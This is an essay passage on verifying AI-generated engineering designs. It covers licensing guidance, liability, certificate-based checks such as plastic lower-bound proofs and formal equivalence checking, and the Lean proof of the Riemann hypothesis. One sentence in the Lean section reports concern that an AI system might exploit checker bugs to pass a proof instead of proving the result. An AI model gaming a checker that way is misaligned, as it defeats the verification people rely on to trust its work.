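A second program gives a stronger test, but how much stronger depends on where its input comes from. If the engineer imports the agent's file, the results will differ only where one program calculates wrongly or reads the file differently. If the engineer builds a new model from the drawings, they have to choose the loads, supports and restraints again, and the results will differ by a few per cent even if both models are reasonable.

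An approximate hand calculation replaces the whole frame with something much simpler. Say a typical interior column supports an area of 7 m by 6 m on each floor. With the factored load from the floor beam, the force at its base is about

10 × 42 × 9.225 ≈ 3,870 kN

If the agent had left out the load on one floor, the solver would report about 3,490 kN. An engineer might dismiss a 10% gap, because a stiff frame shifts some load from one column to another. The engineer can rule out that explanation by adding up the forces in all the columns, which together must carry the total load however the frame distributes it.

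The methods catch different errors:

| Method | A fault in the program | One floor's load missing | Stairwell beams wrongly assumed to be held by the slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same file | No | No | No |
| Import the file into a second program | Usually | No | No |
| Build a new model from the drawings | Usually | Usually | Probably |
| Add up the column forces by hand | Only a large one | Yes | No |

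Most of these checks would not reveal the problem with the stairwell beams, because twisting does not affect how much load reaches the columns. An engineer who built a new model would have to enter the restraint for each beam, and so would at least consider it.

Building a new model is the most demanding of these, and for a large frame it could take weeks. North Carolina's guidelines require only that the engineer be *capable* of reproducing the output. An engineer who has modelled twenty similar frames is capable of modelling this one and could say so without opening the agent's file. On that reading, the requirement is mainly about competence. It usefully stops people from using AI for work they could not do themselves, but an engineer can satisfy it while knowing almost nothing about the design being signed. Another passage in the guidelines goes further and requires that the engineer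 can fully understand the results.

Inverse design raises a different problem. Suppose an algorithm has shaped a steel joint for the same building. The engineer can reproduce the joint's predicted strength with a solver, but no engineer could draw the same shape unaided, and the algorithm may produce a different shape next time if it starts from random candidates. The guidelines do not specify whether the "output" is the predicted strength, which would make the joint acceptable in North Carolina, or the shape, which would rule out inverse design there.

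The checking that NCEES asks for is the easiest standard to apply to all these cases. The engineer can check the frame and the joint with a solver and hand estimates. But nobody has specified how much checking is enough. All the methods in the table are independent checks in some sense, including the ones that would pass the stairwell beams.

Taking part is easy when the engineer builds the model, because the engineer chooses the loads, supports and piece sizes. The number of unknowns makes no difference, since the program only does the arithmetic. If an agent makes those choices and the engineer only opens the finished file, the engineer has made none of the decisions. Under NSPE's wording, even a complete second model would not make up for this. The engineer could comply by settling the main assumptions in writing beforehand and having the agent stop whenever it needs one that isn't on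 the list.

That would have saved the stairwell beams only if someone had thought to list restraint, or if the agent had recognised that it should ask about it. Someone who helped choose an assumption may also be slower to doubt it than a stranger, so the strictest standard is not obviously the safest. If an engineer could choose only one check for this building, a new model built by someone who had never seen the agent's would probably protect the public better than having the signer present during the run.

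### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canadian regulators have addressed opaque tools more directly, and they disagree. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) adds a fourth standard to the American three. It says engineers on projects with safety or environmental risks should not rely on AI outputs unless they "understand the underlying processes and reasoning behind the AI system's output". PEO's *EGBC Practice Advisory* (2025) adopted the same text as a guideline in Ontario.

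Nobody understands a large neural network's computation in that way, so a literal reading would keep surrogate models out of bridge design. An engineer might fairly answer that once the solver has confirmed the final design, they are relying on the solver and no longer on the surrogate, but this replaces a requirement to understand with a requirement to check. Other parts of the same advisory also describe checks that don't depend on following the system's reasoning. They suggest testing a system on a range of cases, comparing software with a textbook example or a hand calculation, and recording the version used. For high-risk work, a separate professional must carry out an independent review.

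Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, openly takes this second route. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) accepts that nobody can inspect the internal logic of most tools built on language models, and that fully verifying such a tool may be impractical. PEGNL says engineers should compensate with closer oversight and an independent review before they rely on the output. They should also test a tool on problems with known answers and check how sensitive it is to small changes in its inputs. As an example of acceptable use, PEGNL describes an engineer who has AI optimise a manual structural design and then verifies the result by hand against the codes. It lists relying solely on AI for a seismic analysis, without professional review, as unacceptable.

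Alberta's approach is simpler. Under APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), engineers should treat AI results "no differently than results from software, calculators, or lookup tables", and must confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. This comparison makes AI seem somewhat more reliable than it is. A table of steel sections gives the same answer every time and lists only sections that exist, whereas the surrogate that predicted a sag of 29.6 mm for a 12 m beam had no 12 m beams in its training data. But APEGA also requires licensed engineers who build AI products to validate and authenticate them, so another professional may be responsible for how some tools behave.

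An engineer should therefore not use the same opaque tool on the same kind of bridge in Vancouver or Toronto, on a literal reading. In St. John's the engineer may use it with extra review, and in Calgary the engineer should treat it like any other software.

These texts are also guidance, but engineers who don't follow PEGNL's guidelines could be disciplined, and they cannot use faulty software as a defence. If someone complains, the committee will look for evidence of verification and oversight in proportion to the type of tool. Engineers and Geoscientists BC requires engineers to keep project records for at least ten years. When AI has generated results or made design decisions, those records must be as complete as if the engineer had done the calculations personally.

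Britain has no general equivalent of the American seal, and its Engineering Council regulates the profession mainly through a register. The Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) adds a fifth principle about engineers' responsibility for the future of technology. The Engineering Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) covers education and how engineers apply for registration. Neither gives instructions for signing a design produced by an AI system. Elsewhere in Europe, Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) advises engineers to use AI to support their own judgement. Every regulator discussed here would accept that advice, but it does not resolve their differences.

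No Australian regulator appears to have published AI guidance for signing engineers. The nearest equivalent is the Board of Professional Engineers of Queensland's *Direct Supervision* (2014), which explains how a registered engineer may supervise an unregistered person. According to Mondaq's *Board takes regulatory action against engineers in Queensland*, the engineer must direct the work, oversee it as it proceeds, evaluate it and take full professional responsibility. This is close to NSPE's position and, like Washington's rule, assumes that the supervised worker is human.

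### Complaints and lawsuits

A licensing board could discipline the office building's engineer for breaking the rules even if nobody was harmed. A client suing for negligence has to show a loss and show that the engineer fell short of the standard of care, which is the skill and care a reasonably competent engineer would use in the same circumstances. An engineer who seals the design of a sound building without having been in responsible charge of it could therefore face discipline but probably no damages. If a beam fails, an engineer who took every reasonable precaution may still escape liability, unless the contract promised more.

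Professional opinion is firm that AI doesn't move this responsibility to anyone else. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), a trade association, interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public owners, technology vendors, AI consultancies, licensing authorities, and insurance and law. The legal and insurance specialists say that liability arises when an engineer relies on a wrong output without reviewing it properly, not from the use of AI by itself. The institute chose the participants for their experience, and their answers are informed forecasts of how courts will behave, based on very few rulings.

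The participants agree less than the institute suggests about what the engineer has to do. A public infrastructure owner told the interviewers, "I care whether the answer is right." A licensing official said the engineer "has to remain in responsible charge of the work". Good checking would satisfy the owner but might not satisfy the official, because the licensing participants also wanted the engineer to be meaningfully involved throughout the work and to know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently.

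Most participants saw no need to document every exchange with an AI system. They wanted firms to be able to explain how AI contributed, how someone reviewed its output and which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected. In a dispute, a log of 2,000 steps would help the office less than a note that the agent had treated every beam as held by the slab and that the engineer had corrected those beside the stairwell. North Carolina's guidelines call for more than the participants did, including records of all data inputs and processing methods.

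The standard of care could also come to include using AI. The ACEC Research Institute raises the possibility that, if most firms use AI to look for mistakes, a lawyer might ask why a particular firm did not. Some public owners already include AI terms in their contracts, covering matters such as disclosure, approval and confidentiality, and an engineer can breach these even if the design is good.

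In the June issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board and a doctoral candidate in structural engineering, proposes how investigators might handle a complaint. Cornett argues that they should ask whether AI was "the right tool, used the right way", under proper professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output, rather than whether the engineer used AI at all. Cornett recommends starting with administrative jobs such as scheduling and summaries before using AI on anything an engineer will seal, and warns investigators to expect inconsistent guidance for now. The framework is a personal view, not NCEES policy. It would let a board consider how well the engineer checked the work and how closely they supervised it, but it doesn't rank the two, so an investigator in the stairwell beams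 case would still have to decide which matters more.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published disciplinary decision or court ruling against an engineer for sealing AI-generated work. In July 2025, the structural engineers' council NCSEA anticipated lawsuits over unsafe AI designs and compared an AI system's mistakes with those of interns and junior engineers. A couple of the ACEC Research Institute's participants said litigation over AI-assisted engineering was beginning to evolve, but the institute names no case. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements.

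Lawyers have fared worse. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes a patent attorney whom the US patent office publicly reprimanded in August for filing a chart with AI-invented citations to the technical record of the patent in dispute. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended a lawyer for six months for a brief that contained AI hallucinations and for false statements to a court about using AI.

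The difference may depend more on how likely errors are to be caught than on who is more careful. An opponent can find in minutes that a citation does not exist. Nobody has a similar reason to check the assumed restraint of a stairwell beam, and the beam may carry light loads for years before anyone finds out that the assumption was wrong.

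## When can a design be checked without knowing how it was found?

Anyone can look up a citation in minutes, no matter what produced it. Some engineering answers are nearly as easy to check, including some that took a lot of work to find.

Solving the equations for the ten-storey frame, for example, takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to find all 100,000 movements. An engineer who is given the movements only has to put them into K u = f and see whether the two sides agree. Each equation involves at most 1,001 unknowns, so this takes about 10⁸ multiplications, roughly 250 times less work. The check is the same whether the movements came from a solver, a neural network or a guess.

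The two sides won't agree exactly, because computers round numbers. In a frame that combines very stiff and very flexible parts, a tiny mismatch in the forces can accompany a large error in the movements, so a careful check includes an estimate of how much the frame could magnify the mismatch.

Finding an answer tends to be harder than checking it because a search may have to cover a huge number of candidates, while a check covers only one. But an answer can also be hard to check on its own. Someone who is told that 8,051 is not a prime number, and tries dividing it by each prime in turn, won't find a factor until the 23rd prime. Someone who is also given the factors 83 and 97 only has to multiply them. The factors are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer that lets someone confirm it without repeating the search. A certificate doesn't have to show how the answer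 was found. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer whether a computer found the factors by trying every prime or somebody noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7².

### A steel beam and two numbers

Structural engineers have a certificate of this kind for steel. It works because steel is ductile, meaning that it can stretch a long way between yielding and breaking. As the bending moment at one point of a beam grows, more of the cross-section there yields. Once all of it has yielded, the moment stops rising at a value called the plastic moment, Mp, and the beam turns at that point like a very stiff hinge. The beam collapses only when it has enough of these plastic hinges to move freely.

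The lower-bound theorem of plasticity turns this behaviour into a test. If some set of internal forces balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the yield strength, a ductile structure will not collapse plastically under those loads. It doesn't matter who or what proposed the forces. *Extended limit design theorems for continuous media* (Drucker, Prager and Greenberg, 1952) extended earlier results on safe loads to any perfectly plastic material, meaning one that yields at a constant stress, and to any history of loading.

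Suppose an AI system proposes a steel beam that spans 8 m, with both ends fixed against rotation, under a factored load of 40 kN per metre. The section has a plastic moment of 170 kNm, close to that of the IPE 300 in the earlier floor beam. The system gives a moment of 160 kNm at each support and at midspan, but no calculation.

The engineer first checks that these moments balance the load. If the ends could rotate freely, the moment at midspan would be

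wL²/8 = 40 × 8² / 8 = 320 kNm

Fixed ends take some of this moment, and in a symmetrical beam the moment at each support plus the moment at midspan must equal 320. Here both are 160, so the forces balance. The engineer then checks that the steel can carry these moments, and 160 is below its capacity of 170. Between the supports and midspan the moment stays within the same range, so it is below 170 everywhere and the beam will not collapse plastically.

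The reason has to do with work, in the physical sense of force times distance. To collapse, this beam needs hinges at both ends and in the middle. If each half tilts by a small angle θ, the end hinges turn by θ each, the middle one turns by 2θ, and the middle of the beam drops by Lθ/2. The load then does work of

40 × L²θ/4 = 640θ

but turning the hinges takes

170 × (θ + 2θ + θ) = 680θ

The load cannot do enough work to turn the hinges, so the beam stays up. The two proposed moments guarantee this without any assumption about hinges. Because they balance the load, the load's work must equal 160 × 4θ, and because they are below 170, that is less than the 170 × 4θ the hinges need. The same argument holds for every pattern of hinges in every frame, so an engineer with a valid set of forces doesn't have to list all the ways the frame might collapse plastically.

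Setting the two amounts of work equal gives the exact collapse load, 16Mp/L², which is 42.5 kN/m. The beam has about 6% to spare.

An engineer who insisted on the usual elastic analysis would reject this beam. That analysis assumes that the steel always springs back when the load comes off, and it gives a moment of wL²/12 = 213 kNm at the supports, well above the plastic moment. Welleman (2021), in *Limit Analysis*, follows a beam of the same kind as the load rises. The ends become hinges at 12Mp/L², which is 31.9 kN/m here, and the middle then takes all the extra moment until the beam collapses at 16Mp/L².

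Several sets of moments therefore balance the same load:

| Where the moments come from | Supports | Midspan | Within 170 kNm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's proposal | 160 | 160 | Yes |
| Elastic analysis | 213 | 107 | No |
| Welleman's method, loading the beam up to 40 kN/m | 170 | 150 | Yes, just |
| Ends treated as free to rotate | 0 | 320 | No |

The theorem requires only one set of moments that fits, so the certificate is valid even though the proposed moments differ from those the beam would have. An ideal beam loaded from zero would have moments of 170 at the supports and 150 at midspan.

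Elastic moments often don't describe real structures either. In *Skeletons*, the structural engineer Jacques Heyman recounts how researchers led by John Baker measured the stresses in new steel office blocks in London in the 1930s and found almost no relation to the values the designers had calculated. One cause was that a column's footing might settle by a few millimetres, which a designer cannot know in advance. If one end of the 8 m beam settles by 10 mm more than the other, the elastic moment rises by about 16 kNm at one support and falls by the same amount at the other, but the collapse load stays at 42.5 kN/m.

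Heyman compares the problem to a four-legged table on an uneven pavement. A computer can calculate the force in each leg, but only by assuming that all four touch the ground, and one of them may not. The calculated forces are still useful because they show one way the table could carry its load. Heyman sums up plastic theory as "If a structure can stand, then it will". Tests on steel beams support this. The German engineer Maier-Leibnitz found that the beams' collapse loads were almost exactly repeatable, however roughly the experiments were set up.

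Human engineers had a derivation for those London offices but did not learn the stresses from it, so losing the derivation matters very little for this one kind of failure.

### What the beam check leaves unsettled

All of this assumes that the ends are fixed. If they can rotate freely, the midspan has to resist all 320 kNm, and the beam collapses at 8Mp/L², or 21.25 kN/m, about half the load it has to carry. The connections and the columns behind them must also resist the 160 kNm at each end, so a certificate for the building would need to include column moments that balance it.

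The theorem does not cover brittle joints, even though their calculated strength may be ample. If the beam is as stiff as an IPE 300, each end must turn about 0.6° after it yields for the beam to carry 40 kN/m. Ductile steel can turn that far, but a poor weld might crack first. The support moment would then fall, and the beam's capacity could drop towards 21 kN/m.

Buckling can also come before plastic collapse. Near the fixed ends, the beam bends the opposite way from the middle, which compresses its bottom edge. A concrete slab that holds the top edge in place does much less to stop the bottom edge from moving sideways, so an engineer who has checked the slab's restraint could still miss this kind of buckling. Thin plates within the section may buckle too. Columns need their own analysis, which Heyman says Baker's team realised early on.

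The two moments also don't show how far the beam will sag. Haukaas (2024), in *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand*, recommends the method for quick capacity calculations but warns that "the deformations remain unknown". If the beam is again an IPE 300, it would sag by about 17 mm under an everyday load of 28 kN/m and 44 mm under the full factored load. The engineer needs the section's stiffness to calculate the sag, but the certificate contains only its strength.

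Fatigue is the slow growth of cracks under repeated loading, at stresses that may be far below yield. It rarely matters for an office floor. On an offshore platform, a wave every six seconds puts the steel through about 5 million load cycles a year. A joint that passes the plastic check for the worst storm may still crack in ordinary weather.

Finally, the load may be wrong, as with the tenant's filing cabinets. A true factored load of 45 kN/m would exceed the beam's collapse load.

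Engineers have standard checks for all of these, and most don't require knowing how the AI system chose the beam. The theorem's usual proof fails for materials that resist sliding mainly through friction, such as many soils, so an engineer can't assume that the method used for the steel beam also works for the ground beneath it.

### Proving that nothing better exists

The two moments prove that the beam can carry 40 kN/m, but they don't rule out that it could carry 50. A claim that an AI system has found the strongest or cheapest design is a claim about every alternative, so it needs a different sort of certificate.

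For some problems there is one. Prager (1957), in *Linear Programming and Structural Design*, showed that finding the collapse load of a ductile beam is a problem in linear programming, the mathematics of maximising or minimising a quantity when all the formulas and limits are linear. For the 8 m beam, L²/8 happens to equal 8, so the problem is to make w as large as possible while

8w = support moment + midspan moment

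and neither moment exceeds 170. Adding the two limits gives 8w ≤ 340, so w cannot exceed 42.5. Moments of 170 and 170 reach that figure. The upper and lower limits meet, and nobody has to search any further.

This works for linear programs in general. If the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, there is a companion problem, the dual, which is to minimise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. Any x and y that satisfy their own limits also satisfy

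cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb

So each y sets an upper bound on every possible x. If an AI system supplies an x and a y that make the two ends of this line equal, that x is the best possible, and an engineer can confirm this with multiplication and addition. In the beam, y gives the weights used to add the limits, and these weights correspond to how far the hinges turn.

The bounds are useful even if they do not meet. For a beam fixed at one end, Prager guesses a collapse pattern and gets an upper bound on the collapse load of 1.25 M₀/a, where M₀ is the plastic moment and a is a length in the layout. The guess is wrong, because the resulting moments exceed M₀ at one point. Scaling the load and moments down until no moment exceeds M₀ gives a lower bound of about 1.11 M₀/a. The true collapse load is 1.14 M₀/a. Prager points out that an analyst can stop once the bounds are close enough for practical purposes.

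Inverse design rarely offers anything like this. The behaviour of a pixelated radio structure isn't a linear function of where the metal is, and a solver run shows how well one pattern works without setting a useful limit on how well others could work. The engineer can confirm that the pattern meets its specification, but usually can't confirm that it is better than the patterns the search didn't try. That is normally enough for a signature, since a design has to be safe and fit for its purpose but the law doesn't require it to be optimal.

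### Programs that supply their own evidence

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a general way of writing software in which a program takes an input x and returns both an answer y and a certificate w. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

One of their examples translates easily into radio engineering. Suppose some transmitters interfere with each other and they must all share two frequencies. A conventional program would only answer whether this can be done without interference. If a certifying program answers yes, it also lists each transmitter's frequency, and the checker confirms that no interfering pair shares one. If it answers no, it supplies a ring with an odd number of transmitters, each interfering with the next. With five in a ring, the frequencies have to alternate A, B, A,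 B, A, and the last one clashes with the first. The engineer can see from the ring that two frequencies aren't enough, without knowing how the program found it or even that such a ring exists whenever the answer is no.

A checker can be much simpler than the program it checks. Mehlhorn and Näher's software library, LEDA, includes a 280-line program that finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a network. The checker for that program has 26 lines. They began using checkers after two major programs, which they had tested extensively, turned out to be wrong when first released.

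McConnell and colleagues insist that, besides having a simple checker, the user must understand why the certificate proves the answer. The engineer who accepts the 8 m beam therefore does not need to understand the AI system's weights, but does need to understand the lower-bound theorem, including the conditions under which it fails.

A certificate also covers only one design, so the engineer has to run the checker again for each new one. If the checker rejects a beam, the beam may still be sound, because the fault may be in the certificate. For example, a certificate with moments of 160 and 140 kNm would fail because they add up to only 300 kNm, but the same beam passes with 160 and 160.

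Two of their warnings apply directly to agents. One is about tampering with the input. A checker for a program that sorts a list needs its own copy of the original list, because the program may have dropped some items and still produced output that is in order. Likewise, a checker for a building should take the loads and restraints from the engineer's specification and the architect's drawings, not from the agent's input file.

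The other warning is about unwritten assumptions. A checker needs an exact definition of a correct answer, so when Mehlhorn and Näher designed checkers for LEDA, they discovered that some of their own specifications were incomplete. An early program for analysing networks, for instance, worked only if every point had at least one connection. Defining a correct building design would raise similar questions, perhaps including what holds each beam in place, before any AI system had designed anything.

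There is no certificate for every problem. McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program can, in a weak sense, be made to produce certificates, but their method needs a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a large neural network that designs structures. Engineers therefore have to look for certificates that suit the answer, as they did with the beam, and can't use any that depend on trusting the network.

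### Comparing two versions of a chip

Digital chip designers routinely accept circuits whose design no one has followed step by step. An engineer describes what a circuit must do in a hardware language, and a program called a synthesis tool turns the description into gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR. The tool then rearranges the gates, possibly making thousands of changes, to save space, time or power.

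Take an alarm that must sound if a and b are both on, or if a and c are both on. Written directly, it needs three gates:

(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

The tool may replace this with two gates:

a AND (b OR c)

There are only eight combinations of inputs, so an engineer can try them all. That is impossible for a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, which has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Testing a sample can miss errors, and McConnell and colleagues cite the bug in Intel's Pentium processor as an example.

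Formal equivalence checking replaces the tests with a proof. The checker connects both versions to the same inputs and adds gates that output a 1 whenever the versions disagree. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then either finds an input that produces a 1 or proves that none exists. An engineer can confirm a disagreement by trying that input on both circuits. A proof that the circuits always agree may be very long, but many SAT solvers can record it in a form that a simpler program can check. Researchers have used related methods to prove limited facts about neural networks for aircraft.

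The method works equally well if a language model rearranged the gates. But it proves only that the new circuit does what the original description requires. If the description makes the alarm sound when a and b are on but mistakenly leaves out c, an equivalent chip will have the same error. The method does not normally cover heat, manufacturing faults or whether signals arrive in time, which chip designers check in other ways. And if an agent wrote both the description and the gates, the check compares two pieces of the agent's own work. Someone still has to compare the description with what the customer wanted.

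### Seventeen million lines of proof

This kind of checking now goes further in mathematics than in any branch of engineering. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, without a paper that a person could read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

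The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel does the checking. A person or an AI system can find the steps in any way, but the kernel accepts only steps that follow logically.

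A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certification rested on four points:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, which dozens of people had confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
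4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

Only the fourth point is about logic. The other three guard against a valid proof of the wrong statement, or a file that nobody else can run. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out these points eight days before the proof appeared, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog.

Buzzard uses a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a statement can go wrong. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but its whole numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. Engineers don't usually have that protection, because leaving a load out of a specification makes it easier for the design to pass.

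A sound proof can also prove less than the claim it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. But a reader who saw only that the Lean file had passed could have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been checked, much as a client might misread a report headed "all checks passed" that covered the beams but not their connections.

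The Riemann proof was easier to trust because the statement it had to prove already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. The community put that statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, then used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge's code proved. This is the same precaution as giving a checker its own copy of the input.

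The proof checkers also needed checking. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found a short series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. Breitner built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false result. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran another set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

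Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the hypothesis is true before they understand why. Rubinstein has used AI models to write a guide to the proof. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the Lean proof, about 76,000 lines long, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. It may be easier to study, but it did not make the theorem more certain.

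### From theorems to buildings

Even perfect software can't give an engineer quite the same assurance about a building. The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, so once the definitions are right, there is nothing outside mathematics to compare it with. A proof about a beam assumes values for the strength of the steel, the stiffness of the supports and the weight of the building's contents. It can make verification as strict as in Lean, but it cannot replace validation.

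The specification is also harder to write. Even in mathematics, a formal statement can depend on a lot of detail. Buzzard describes one of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. A building's specification has to cover loads, materials, supports, connections, fire, corrosion and construction, and much of it exists only as drawings, codes and habits.

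A check settles only what its specification states, and only if its assumptions hold. An engineer could have a formal proof that every beam in the office is strong enough if the slab stops its top edge from moving sideways. The proof would still be correct if the slab didn't restrain a beam beside the stairwell, but that beam could twist and fail.

A better specification could require the agent to name, for each beam that relies on the slab, the slab panels on both sides and how they connect to the steel. A short program could compare this list with the architect's floor plan, find no panel on the stairwell side, and flag the beam for the engineer. The program would not need a record of how the agent designed the frame, but someone would have to think of restraint before they could write this check.

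## What does knowing the derivation add to a passed check?

An engineer who could follow how the agent designed the frame might be more likely to notice the problem with the stairwell beams, but further checks might be just as likely to reveal it. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since scientists began to rely on computations too long for anyone to follow.

### Processes that nobody can follow

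Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if, at the time, that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. For a calculation, these are roughly the steps that justify the result. Opacity therefore depends on what the person knows. The formula wL²/8 is opaque to an apprentice who has only learned to plug numbers into it, and stops being opaque once someone explains where it comes from. A process is *essentially* opaque if people cannot know all those steps.

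By this definition an ordinary solver is essentially opaque, because no one could examine in a lifetime every operation it performs on the ten-storey frame. Humphreys thinks most simulations are opaque in this way. An engineer who refused to rely on any opaque process would have to give up the solver as well as the neural network.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two obstacles to checking the steps of a computation. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them, or may have a record of every step but be unable to check them all. They also allow people to group steps together. Someone who understands a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) can treat it as one step.

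Engineers find a solver less troubling than a network that does just as much arithmetic, perhaps because they can group the solver's operations under a heading such as "eliminate the unknowns one at a time" and know why that procedure gives the right movements. Nobody can yet do the same for most of the weights in a large network.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek argue that people can know things from a process they cannot follow. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. On this view, an engineer can be justified in believing a simulation's prediction of how far a structure will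 sag because the simulation is reliable.

In Goldman's theory, the believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect a researcher who relies on a method to be able to give reasons for trusting it. They list four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation.
2. Robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. In one example, two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, but one had 5 to 10% more of the population affected.
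3. The history of earlier successes and failures with the same techniques.
4. Expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the range of results that people will accept.

Durán and Formanek give four sources of support for a simulation's reliability. They rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure how strong any of the four is. Each source also needs support of its own, since a faulty test can't show that a simulation is reliable. They admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

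Engineers already treat solvers much like this. They trust a finite element program because it reproduces published hand calculations and has a long record, though few of them have read its code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a related view of simulations as instruments that people refine and calibrate.

Reliability is an average over many cases, but the engineer signs for one building. Suppose an AI system has sized 10,000 beams and got 10 wrong, so it is right 99.9% of the time. If 200 of those beams were next to stairwells and all 10 errors were among them, it is right only 95% of the time for beams next to stairwells. To know which figure to use, the engineer has to suspect that stairwells matter, and wouldn't get that suspicion from a track record. So reliabilism also requires some understanding, though it may be of beams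 in general and the tool's weak spots rather than of how the tool chose this particular beam.

### The four-colour theorem

Other people think that anyone who vouches for a result needs reasons for the result itself. Mathematicians and philosophers had this argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They write that their unprecedented use of computers dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to the proof.

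The proof supposes that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. This map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand. But a map with any of those arrangements can be reduced to a smaller one that also needs five colours, so it can't have been the smallest. People can follow this argument, but they need a computer to carry out all the case-by-case calculations.

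Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, trace the debate that followed. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs had traditionally been convincing, capable of being written in a formal language, and "surveyable", meaning that a person could check them. The new proof was not surveyable, and mathematicians believed the part no one could check because they trusted a machine. Tymoczko said that this trust rests on "a complex set of empirical factors", much like trust in a laboratory instrument. He did not reject the theorem, but concluded that mathematicians now knew it partly by experiment and would have to change their concept of proof.

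Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A mathematician's argument that is too hard for Teller to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer introduced an empirical element but denied that this was new, because people who calculate by hand also rely on having calculated correctly. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known partly from experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

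Appel recalled that at an early talk about the proof of the four-color theorem, people over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

Teller's distinction helps mathematicians more than engineers. A frame may be sound even if nobody can survey its design, just as an unsurveyable proof may be valid. But an engineer's signature also certifies that the engineer had good grounds for approving the design, and those grounds depend on how it was checked.

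Secco and Pereira also use a distinction by O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why the steps together are enough. Mathematicians could see why the steps in the proof of the four-colour theorem were enough but could not check each one, and engineers are in the same position with a solver. An agent's long log can let an engineer check each step without seeing why the steps together are enough. With a neural network that only outputs "IPE 300", the engineer can do neither.

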